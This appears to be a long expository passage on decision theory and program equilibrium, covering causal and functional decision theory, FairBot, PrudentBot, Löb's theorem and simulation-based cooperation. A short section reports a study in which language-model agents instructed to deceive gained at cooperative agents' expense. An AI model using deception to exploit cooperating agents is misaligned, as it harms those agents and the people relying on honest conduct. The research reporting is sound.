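A causal decision theorist can accept that the copies' moves must be equal and still reject the comparison of 3 with 1. No signal passes between the machines while they decide, so defecting would earn the agent 1 more whatever the copy is going to do. On this view, the agent can infer from the equality that it won't earn 4, but it still has no influence over the other machine.

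Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that the agent should ask which output of its decision procedure, rather than which physical act, brings about the best outcome. As in updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the result of a computation that both machines carry out, so it doesn't need to signal its copy. Functional decision theory (FDT) shares this idea with Yudkowsky's earlier *timeless decision theory*.

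Levinstein and Soares defend the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). They call the relation between the two machines *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that implementations of the same mathematical function give the same result for logical rather than causal reasons, and would still match if that result were different.

Soares and Fallenstein express the disagreement as a choice between two diagrams. In a standard causal diagram, each machine's move is a separate point with an arrow to the payoff. To evaluate an action, the causal theorist changes the agent's own move and leaves the other machine's move fixed. The alternative diagram adds a point for the output of the shared algorithm, with arrows to both moves, so changing that output changes both moves.

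The second diagram gives the right answer for copies, but someone has to draw it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats a twin's policy as a logical consequence of the agent's, and concludes that this requires "something like a formal theory of logical causality". Letting the agent choose a whole policy instead of a single act isn't enough, because in a physical diagram the twin's policy still doesn't depend on the agent's.

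Soares and Fallenstein also argue that causal decision theory gives different advice at different times, even when the agent's preferences stay the same. Suppose an agent can rewrite its code, and someone will then copy it and make the copies play against each other. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends rewriting the code to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. With the payoffs in our table, this raises the agent's expected payoff from 1 to 3. If the agent can rewrite its code only after the copying, the theory recommends no such change, because each copy treats the other's decision as fixed.

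A causal theorist can answer that the facts have changed, because a rewrite before the copying causes both machines to cooperate, while a rewrite afterwards affects only one. Soares and Fallenstein accept that someone who can reprogram just one of the machines after the copying should make it defect. They disagree with the causal theorist about whether an unaltered copy that is deciding what to do is in a similar position to that programmer. The copy can't change its decision while the same code on the other machine decides differently.

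### Why not simply treat the move as evidence?

Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating with a copy, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that cooperation in this game is nothing new in itself. Reasoning from the shared algorithm gives a different recommendation when the agent's action is evidence about something that its algorithm doesn't determine.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example about blackmail. An investment agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if either the scandal will not happen and the agent would pay, or the scandal will happen and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this and asks for the money.

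When the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays $100 million to avoid the news that it has lost $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that pays receives the message whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or $100.2 million. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150, or $0.6 million.

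The agent's algorithm determines what the researcher predicts, and therefore whether the message arrives, but not whether there is a scandal. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the algorithm does determine the other player's move. An agent that distinguishes these two cases can refuse the researcher and still cooperate with its copy.

### What the critics say

Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticism. He thinks it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, but grants that neither side can prove its view from premises both accept.

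Schwarz disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Whatever one twin does, the other gets more by defecting. But players who cooperate with their twins get more on average, because their twins cooperate too, so each side can claim to do better by its own measure. Schwarz accepts that one could ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent, but notes that the answer depends on the environment. If someone punished every agent that used FDT, the engineer should choose another rule.

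An engineer writing one program to run on both machines in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma should make it cooperate, because each copy then earns 3 instead of 1. A causal decision theorist writing the program will agree. The dispute is about whether the program, once it is running, has a good reason of its own to cooperate.

Schwarz suggests that agents could also be made to cooperate by making them care about each other. If player A values B's payoff as much as its own, it compares total payoffs. When B cooperates, the total is 6 if A cooperates and 4 if A defects. When B defects, the totals are 4 and 2. Cooperating is better by 2 in both cases, so causal decision theory recommends it. But this agent also cooperates with a program that always defects, and so earns 0 for its owner. An agent that recognises copies can cooperate with them without also cooperating with programs that always defect.

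MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a forum post that he describes as less careful than a philosophy paper, includes a more alarming case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated your choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. You learn from a note that the simulation took the right box. FDT still recommends the left box, because if your algorithm returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would be no bomb.

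A defender of FDT can answer that agents who take the left box almost never face a bomb and nearly always save $100. MacAskill replies that you can see the bomb, and that someone who knows exactly what each action will bring should choose the one with the better outcome. This is a strong objection to ignoring what you have already observed about a simulation of yourself, but a weaker objection to cooperating with a twin, since neither twin has seen the other's move. An agent that follows evidential decision theory avoids the bomb and still cooperates with its twin, so you can reject FDT's advice about the bomb without having to defect against a twin.

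MacAskill also questions how much the theory covers. Someone might predict your choice in Newcomb's problem from where you come from, knowing that people from Scotland tend to take one box and people from England tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run your algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT treats the prediction as fixed and recommends taking both boxes. Yet the success of people who take one box was a main motivation for the theory. The objection limits where the argument from a shared algorithm applies, but it doesn't affect exact copies, because they do share an algorithm.

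### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

The most serious difficulty also applies to exact copies. Suppose the shared code returns "cooperate". To evaluate defecting, the agent has to suppose that the same code returns "defect" on the same input. This supposition is false in the same way as a wrong answer to a sum, and it isn't clear what else would be true if it were. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine a world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, he imagines one whose laws of nature are so different that it contains no atoms.

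Schwarz points out that mathematicians reason from false assumptions only to derive contradictions from them. If an agent reasoned this way about its own output, it could derive anything, including that one of the boxes in Newcomb's problem would contain a round square. He adds that if an agent supposes a falsehood about its output while remaining certain of basic arithmetic, its probabilities become inconsistent, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.

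The same fault produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent used a false condition to conclude that taking the $10 bill would bring it nothing. Nesov's rule prevents this for one kind of idealised agent, but it doesn't give a general account of what would be true if a computation had a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares list finding such an account as the main open question for their theory, and Soares and Fallenstein concede that no fully satisfactory one exists.

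Causal decision theory also has unresolved cases. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends it against Adam Elga's argument that it faces a dilemma if the laws of nature determine every action. Schwarz, who supports the theory, reports that two 2021 papers suggest it gives problematic advice in some sequences of choices. These problems show that considering only causal effects doesn't settle every question about actions an agent won't take, though they don't supply the account that FDT is missing.

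Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition when the agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent that defects in this situation. Such agents exist, so the supposition isn't a contradiction. This may work well for an agent that doesn't know its own code. But an agent that gets its code by quining knows which program it is, and that program either defects or doesn't. To suppose that it is another kind of agent, it would have to set aside its knowledge of its own source code, which it used to recognise its copy.

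## What if the other program is not an exact copy?

CliqueBot cooperates only if the other program's source code matches its own character for character. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge report Howard's observation that adding a few spaces to a program makes it a player of a different "type", although in most programming languages the spaces don't affect how it runs. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that an added comment is also enough to prevent cooperation, and that a CliqueBot written in C++ and one written in Python will defect against each other.

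Suppose one programmer submits the CliqueBot shown earlier, which tests whether `opponent_code == my_code`. Call this version 1. Another programmer has the same idea but puts the two names in the opposite order:

```python
# version 2
if my_code == opponent_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

When version 1 meets version 2, both comparisons fail, so both programs defect and earn 1. Each would have earned 3 against an exact copy. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* likens a population of such programs to "all-out war between incompatible cliques".

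Giving CliqueBot a list of other texts to accept helps only if every program on the list would cooperate in return, and someone has to work that out before submitting the program. Suppose version 1's author adds the text of version 2 to such a list. Version 2 still cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects while the edited version 1 cooperates, and the edit lowers the payoff of version 1's author from 1 to 0.

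### Testing for equal behavior

A program could instead cooperate with any opponent that is functionally equivalent to it. The difficulty is that no test for equivalence works in every case. Suppose that `same_behavior(p, q)` always determines correctly whether two programs return the same move on every input. With its own source code in `me` and the text of "always cooperate" in `always_c`, we could then write:

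```python
def awkward(x):
    if same_behavior(me, always_c):
        return "defect"
    else:
        return "cooperate"
```

If the test returns "yes", `awkward` defects against everyone, so it is not equivalent to "always cooperate". If the test returns "no", `awkward` cooperates with everyone, so it is equivalent. The test is wrong either way. The same diagonal argument ruled out a perfect `predict` in the previous section. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*, meaning that no program can solve every instance of it. Many pairs of programs are still easy to prove equivalent.

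Even a perfect test for functional equivalence would not give the right answer for every pair. A program could store the text of version 1 and cooperate only if its opponent's code is that text. It would return the same move as version 1 on every input, so the two are functionally equivalent. When they meet, however, this program cooperates and version 1 defects, because each receives the other's text as input and the two texts differ.

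A player needs to know how the opponent will respond to the player's own code. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge therefore let strategies refer to moves instead of program text. They replace general programs with decision trees and attach a condition to each branch, such as "the other player cooperates". They then use *model checking*, a standard method for testing whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical formula. An outcome is *coherent* if it satisfies the condition attached to each move in it.

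If both players cooperate exactly when the other does, joint cooperation is coherent, even if one of them writes the condition differently, for example as "the other player does not defect". But joint defection is coherent too. Other pairs of strategies have no coherent outcome, or three. There are three if player 1 cooperates exactly when both cooperate, and player 2 defects exactly when both defect. The only incoherent outcome is then the one where player 1 cooperates alone. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that a method with several answers, or none, isn't an algorithm for choosing a move.

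### Cooperation by proof

FairBot replaces the condition "the other player cooperates" with one that is either true or false before anyone moves:

```python
if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates when it reads my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about what programs return because programs can be encoded as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a program with this property *unexploitable*.

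Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other cooperates, so it may seem that neither can go first and that both searches will fail. Critch writes that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen consider the question got it wrong at first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that about 95% of roughly 100 computer science students and faculty also predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

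The two programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. His proof uses Löb's theorem, which also explains why the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the smaller bill. By this theorem, a formal system that includes arithmetic and proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P.

A sound system cannot prove the statement in quotation marks for a false P, because it would then also prove P and so would not be sound. This is so even though the statement is true for every P, since everything a sound system proves is true.

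Suppose two FairBots have different source code. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. From the code of FairBot 1, if B has a proof, then A is true. From the code of FairBot 2, if A has a proof, then B is true.
2. Any proof of "A and B" can be extended to a proof of A and to a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, then A and B are both true.
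4. PA can prove step 3 from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument uses only the rule in step 1, which each program could implement in its own way. It doesn't require comparing the two programs' texts or assuming that their moves are equal.

### Where self-reference enters

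FairBot's rule already refers to FairBot, because FairBot looks for a proof about what the opponent does with `my_code`. Löb's theorem involves a separate self-reference, which avoids an endless chain of predictions about predictions. The proof of the theorem starts by supposing that the system proves □P → P, where □X means "X has a proof" and the arrow means "if, then".

1. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence Ψ for which the system proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). In words, Ψ holds exactly when P is true if Ψ has a proof.
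2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. By step 1, □Ψ → P then has a proof as well. So does □Ψ, because the system can check the proof of Ψ line by line. Together these give a proof of P, which establishes □Ψ → □P.
3. Since □P → P by assumption, it follows that □Ψ → P.
4. By step 1, the statement in step 3 is equivalent to Ψ. We have therefore proved Ψ, and □Ψ is true.
5. From □Ψ and step 3, we get P.

For the two FairBots, P is the statement that both cooperate. Critch and his co-authors find this proof hard to relate to the programs, because Ψ isn't about anything either program does. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, whose text refers to itself and whose first line states that the text is a proof of P. They leave this as an open problem.

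### Proofs of limited length

No program can determine in every case whether a proof exists, so FairBot as described can't be run. A practical version has to stop searching at some point. In Critch's version, FairBot tries every possible proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none proves that the other program will cooperate.

If *k* is too small, two copies find no proof and both defect. Even when *k* is large, it isn't obvious that Löb's theorem still helps, because the proof of cooperation must fit within *k* characters.

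Critch proved a version of the theorem for this case. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the system proves that, for all *k* above some value, *p*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. If *f* grows quickly enough, the system also proves that *p*(*k*) is true for all *k* above some possibly larger value. In the proof system of the 2022 paper, *f* only needs to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For FairBot, *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster.

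The proof fits because one argument covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* takes little more than writing that number down, and a trillion has only 40 binary digits. So as the limit rises, the proof's length grows much more slowly than the space allowed for it.

Critch's result also covers programs that are not copies of FairBot. He considers any agent that cooperates whenever it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates, within a search limit that rises with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if they have different limits and use different programming languages.

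A more lenient rule can lead to a worse result. Critch and colleagues consider a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD can't prove that "always defect" defects, so it cooperates and earns 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. But when two CUPODs with high limits meet, Löb's theorem implies that each finds a proof that both defect. They therefore both defect and earn 1 each, while two FairBots earn 3 each.

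In 2022 nobody had proved what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for one proof system, whose axioms assign the numbers 0 and 1 to the two moves without specifying which is which. So swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. In our table, FairBot earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. Duclaux and colleagues also verified the argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

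Like the proof search in Slepnev's earlier agent, this one is far too slow to use if it tries every text in turn. Critch and colleagues pointed out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of that proof depend on how the two programs are written, so a designer has to balance speed against the range of opponents a program can handle. Critch and colleagues expected that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer with existing proof software, but left this as an open problem too.

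### PrudentBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the argument to FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems. The systems can even contradict each other, as long as they have enough in common for Löb's theorem to apply. For example, a FairBot that assumes Peano arithmetic is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes it is inconsistent.

FairBot also cooperates with "always cooperate", which earns it 3 when it could have earned 4 by defecting. The paper gives an example in which this looks absurd rather than decent. Suppose you have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could have mutated and put you in hospital, but it didn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma against a player that always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating.

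PrudentBot avoids this by checking how the opponent treats a defector. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against "always defect".

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom when, for example, its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against "always defect" because no proof exists that "always defect" cooperates. PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, and PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PA+1 can easily prove it using the extra axiom.

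The paper proves that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against "always cooperate". The proof of cooperation first shows that the opponent defects against "always defect". The only remaining condition is that PA proves the opponent cooperates, and this follows from Löb's theorem as before.

PrudentBot's check against a third program is necessary within a large class of agents. The paper defines *modal agents*, whose moves depend only on which statements about their opponent's moves have proofs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they behave identically. If a modal agent checks only how the opponent responds to it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that it cooperates with "always cooperate". The agent cannot distinguish these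 two opponents because both provably cooperate with it.

As with CliqueBot, someone could write an opponent that singles out PrudentBot and defects against it. The paper gives a less arbitrary example, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with "always defect". PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot, but such opponents seem unlikely to arise naturally.

### Cooperation by simulation

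A program as complicated as a large neural network may have no short proof of what it returns, but a computer can still run it. Running the opponent isn't enough, though, because two programs that each simulate the other never finish.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a small amount of randomness. His program, ε-grounded FairBot, works like this:

```python
with probability ε:
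    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent on my_code and copy its move
```

Suppose two of these programs meet. Usually the first program simulates its opponent, which simulates the first program, and so on. With probability ε, each run cooperates without starting another simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1, after an average of 1/ε runs. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that move, so the first program cooperates too. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains have more than 100.

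Oesterheld compares his ε-grounded FairBot to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The innermost simulation takes the place of the first round.

Cooperating at random lowers the program's payoff when the opponent defects. Against "always defect", the program earns 0 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − ε. The defector's expected payoff is 4ε + (1 − ε), or 1 + 3ε. With ε = 0.05, these payoffs are 0.95 and 1.15. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

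If ε is too large, defecting becomes profitable. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with probability *p*. The opponent then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the player expects

1 + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) − *p* = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

If ε is below 2/3, the player's payoff increases with *p*, so the player does best by cooperating every time and earns 3. If ε is exactly 2/3, the player earns 3 whatever *p* is. If ε is above 2/3, the player does better by always defecting. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives the same limit of 2/3 for the same payoff table.

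The next table lists the expected payoff of each program against four kinds of opponent. The payoffs hold if the proof searches have high enough limits and ε is at most 2/3. A "rewritten version" is a program that follows the same rule but has different source code.

| Program | Exact copy | Rewritten version | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
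| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 − ε |

### Do the different methods work together?

If programs that prove things cooperated only with each other, and programs that simulate did the same, there would still be rival cliques, only larger ones. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that this doesn't happen. When FairBot meets ε-grounded FairBot, the argument is short:

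1. If PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then ε-grounded FairBot does too, whether it acts at random or copies the move.
3. So if PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can prove this step, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

The note also covers CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), a program from Critch and colleagues that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. This is easy to prove against ε-grounded FairBot without Löb's theorem, because ε-grounded FairBot copies its opponent's move.

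PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against "always defect", but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with that program by chance. The note therefore changes PrudentBot slightly, so that it requires a proof that the opponent defects against "always defect" with probability at least θ, a number its programmer chooses. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, a threshold of 0.9 works but 0.99 doesn't.

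With suitable values of ε and θ, any two of FairBot, PrudentBot, CIMCIC and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other and are in equilibrium. Two programmers can therefore cooperate without agreeing on the source code, or even on a method. CliqueBot is incompatible with all four because it defects against them.

### Games with more players

ε-grounded FairBot runs into trouble when there are three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so by the tenth generation there would be about 600 simulations on average, and the process might never end.

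Simulating one randomly chosen opponent keeps the process finite, but a program may then punish the wrong player. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* describes a game where player 1 can fine either player 2 or player 3. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or only because its own simulation showed player 3 defecting, so player 1 can't tell which of them to fine.

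Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having each program first draw a random number of earlier rounds to simulate. If the number is 0, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players in those rounds, and changes the random numbers they receive so that each runs as if it were in an earlier round. Each simulated program has fewer rounds left to simulate than the program that started it, so the process ends. The program can also base its move on the whole simulated history, whereas ε-grounded FairBot uses only its opponent's last move.

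How much the new programs achieve depends on whether they can read the same random numbers. If they can, simulation supports every achievable combination of payoffs that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, the new programs still support more equilibria than ε-grounded FairBot, even with two players. But the paper proves that no simulation-based program can then reach everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and leaves open exactly what is possible. A folk theorem does hold without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. Our prisoner's dilemma is such a game, since A's payoff is 1, plus 3 if B cooperates, minus 1 if A cooperates.

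### Partial information about the opponent

The programs so far receive their opponent's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive only a list of possible opponents, with a probability for each. Their version of FairBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents that provably cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold. It can be exploited, because the actual opponent may be one that does not provably cooperate.

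They also prove a limit on what partial information can achieve. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that makes a different move without changing the information the opponent's program receives. Then, if nobody randomizes over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means joint defection. For example, if player A's program can't distinguish FairBot from "always defect", player B can submit "always defect" without losing A's cooperation. So programs that use proof or simulation don't need the opponent's text to match a particular program, but they do need some reliable information about what the opponent will do.

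### Trials with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. They collected 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, gave 12 models the source code of each one, and asked whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then ran the programs to check the answers.

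The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names of variables and functions with random strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it wasn't relying mainly on descriptive names. Other models depended heavily on reasoning in writing before they answered. Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs rose from 40.2% to 79.7% when the researchers asked it to reason this way. Programs that used random numbers were harder to classify. The test is much easier than FairBot's task, because the opponent is simple and always the same. FairBot has to establish how its opponent responds to FairBot, which may itself be reasoning about the opponent.

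In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other in ten separate runs of ten stages each. At every stage, each agent submitted a program that could read its opponent's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Before the next stage, each agent saw its opponent's latest program and the results. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped.

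The programs used the opponent's code most at the first stage. Later programs relied more on the history of moves, and the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. The agents still adapted to the opponent's previous program. From the second stage on, a language model acting as judge found no reaction to it in only 9.9% of cases. Deceptive and purely payoff-maximizing agents made moderate gains at the expense of the cooperative ones.

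Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also modelled a population in which types of agent spread if they earn more than average. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the payoff-maximizing agents took over whatever the starting mix.

These results are weak evidence about cooperation in a single round. A program that plays ten rounds can punish a defection in the next round without reading any code, as tit for tat does. Strategies for the repeated game are also common in language models' training data, as the researchers acknowledge.

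*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tests a related idea with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and applies the dictator's. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

The strategy that finished first, Mirror, shares exactly when the recipient would share with it. This is close to FairBot's rule but doesn't require a proof. Mirror shared with itself and with every other strategy except Selfish, which always keeps the money. Selfish came last, and Generous, which always shares, came second to last. As with the tree strategies earlier, two Mirrors could both share or both refuse and still be following their rule. The model used the outcome where both share.

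Glass's results depend on the payoffs and on the mix of strategies. If the sum is 60, a model gains about as much when one dictator gives it half as it loses in total by sharing with five recipients, so it gives up little by sharing conditionally. FairBot defects if it can't find a proof, but a model may misread a cooperative strategy or share with one that won't share in return. The game therefore tests whether a model can interpret stated intentions, and gives no guarantee like FairBot's.

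### What the programs still use their own code for

CliqueBot checks whether the opponent's source code matches its own. FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot don't make this comparison, but they still need their own code. FairBot needs it to state the claim it tries to prove, that the opponent cooperates when given FairBot's code. ε-grounded FairBot needs it as the input for its simulation of the opponent. Both programs can get their code by quining, and Oesterheld has written a quining version of ε-grounded FairBot in Scheme.

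A program can be exploited if it reasons about another program's code instead of its own. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes JustBot, which contains a stored copy of FairBot's text and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot needs no quine, because the text it stores belongs to a different program. It makes the same moves as FairBot against every modal agent, but a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can exploit it. JustBot proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates. The opponent reads JustBot's text, which differs from FairBot's, and defects, so JustBot earns 0. FairBot can't be exploited this way because its proof is about its own code.

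Proof or simulation can show that an opponent will cooperate with FairBot in this game, but that reveals little about what the opponent would do in any other situation. A match between two programs' source code shows that they will behave the same way whenever they receive the same input.

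## Should an agent treat every copy of its code as itself?

When two programs have the same source code and the same input, a UDT agent treats the moves of both as its own choice. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Vanessa Kosoy (posting on LessWrong as Squark) argues that source code is too little information to define an agent's identity. A programmer who installs an agent in a robot knows where the agent is, so she sees no reason for the programmer to let the agent consider itself to be something else just because that thing has the same code.

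### The anti-Newcomb problem

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides whether to fill the second box by predicting the player's choice. Kosoy changes whose choice the prediction is about. Omega, the imaginary predictor, doesn't simulate the player at all. It simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, and puts $1,000,000 in the second box if that agent would take only the second box. As a world program, with 1 for taking only the second box and 2 for taking both, this is:

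```python
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if udt() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

If the player is a UDT agent, `agent()` and `udt()` run the same code, and the problem is the same as Newcomb's. The agent therefore takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000.

If the player follows causal decision theory, it takes both boxes. The call to `udt()` still returns 1, so the second box is full and the player gets $1,001,000. A player with different code can get the extra $1,000, but the UDT agent can't, because any change in its output would also change the output of the simulation.

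Kosoy takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the usual form of UDT, not as an argument for causal decision theory. She says it shows that UDT is not *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent using it would choose to replace it if it could. A UDT agent would raise its payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000 by rewriting itself as a causal agent before the game. This assumes that the agent in Omega's simulation has no chance to rewrite itself. If it had one, it might do the same and take both boxes, and the real player would then find the second box empty.

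A commenter, drnickbone, had already posted the problem as a difficulty for timeless decision theory, and Kosoy added links to the earlier posts. When Dai asked what the problem modeled, Kosoy replied that she had no realistic scenario in mind and had made the problem up to show what is wrong with quining in UDT.

### Identity by origin

An agent's *precursor* is the programmer or earlier program that wrote it. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega's simulation doesn't depend on which agent the precursor builds, so the precursor's choice doesn't affect whether the second box is full. An agent that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more either way.

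Kosoy proposes that the agent reason from this position, and so define itself by its origin instead of its source code. The commenter jessicat described the idea as asking what agent a UDT agent would design, then doing what that agent does. Kosoy said this sounded about right.

The proposal also has to work when Omega simulates an agent that follows it. Kosoy considers a version where Omega simulates an agent that follows XDT, her name for the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be. She expects XDT to take both boxes and get only $1,000. If the precursor knows that XDT takes both boxes, it also knows that the second box will be empty. An agent that takes only that box would get nothing, so no other agent does better than XDT.

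To state the proposal formally, Kosoy uses three programs. The precursor P takes no input and returns another program, the successor A, which is the agent. The universe U also takes no input and returns a utility, like `world()`. The agent receives an input *i* from a set of possible inputs I and must return an output from a set O. Her formula for the usual form of UDT is:

(1) A(*i*) = (argmax<sub>*f*: I → O</sub> E[U() | A(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every *j* in I])(*i*)

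Here *f* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and E[U() | …] is the expected utility if the condition after the bar holds. The expectation is over the agent's logical uncertainty about U(). The argmax picks the mapping with the highest expected utility, and the final (*i*) applies that mapping to the input the agent received. This is Dai's UDT1.1 in another notation. Quining allows the agent A to appear in its own definition.

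The simplest way to bring in the precursor is to change the condition:

(2) A(*i*) = (argmax<sub>*f*: I → O</sub> E[U() | P()(*j*) = *f*(*j*) for every *j* in I])(*i*)

P() is the program that the precursor returns, and P()(*j*) is the output of that program on input *j*. Under formula (1), the agent supposes that its own source code has certain outputs, and this supposition applies to every copy of the code. Under formula (2), it supposes that the precursor built a program with those outputs. A no longer appears on the right side, so the agent doesn't need its own source code. Kosoy wanted a theory that would also apply to agents without access to their code, which seem to include humans.

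### Why the simplest version fails

Suppose the agent in Omega's simulation and the successor both use formula (2). Omega doesn't run P, so its simulation doesn't depend on what the precursor builds, and Kosoy's reasoning implies that the successor should take both boxes.

However, the successor may be uncertain what P returns and suspect that it returns an agent that reasons by formula (2). If so, supposing that P built an agent that takes only the second box is evidence that agents who reason by formula (2) do the same. Omega is simulating such an agent, so the supposition makes a full box more likely, which restores the connection that Kosoy wanted to remove.

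Even a weak connection between the kind of agent P builds and the contents of the box is enough to make the successor take one box. Let *a* be the probability of a full box if P built an agent that takes one box, and *b* the probability if P built an agent that takes both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*a* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*b* + 1,000, so the successor takes one box whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.1 percentage points.

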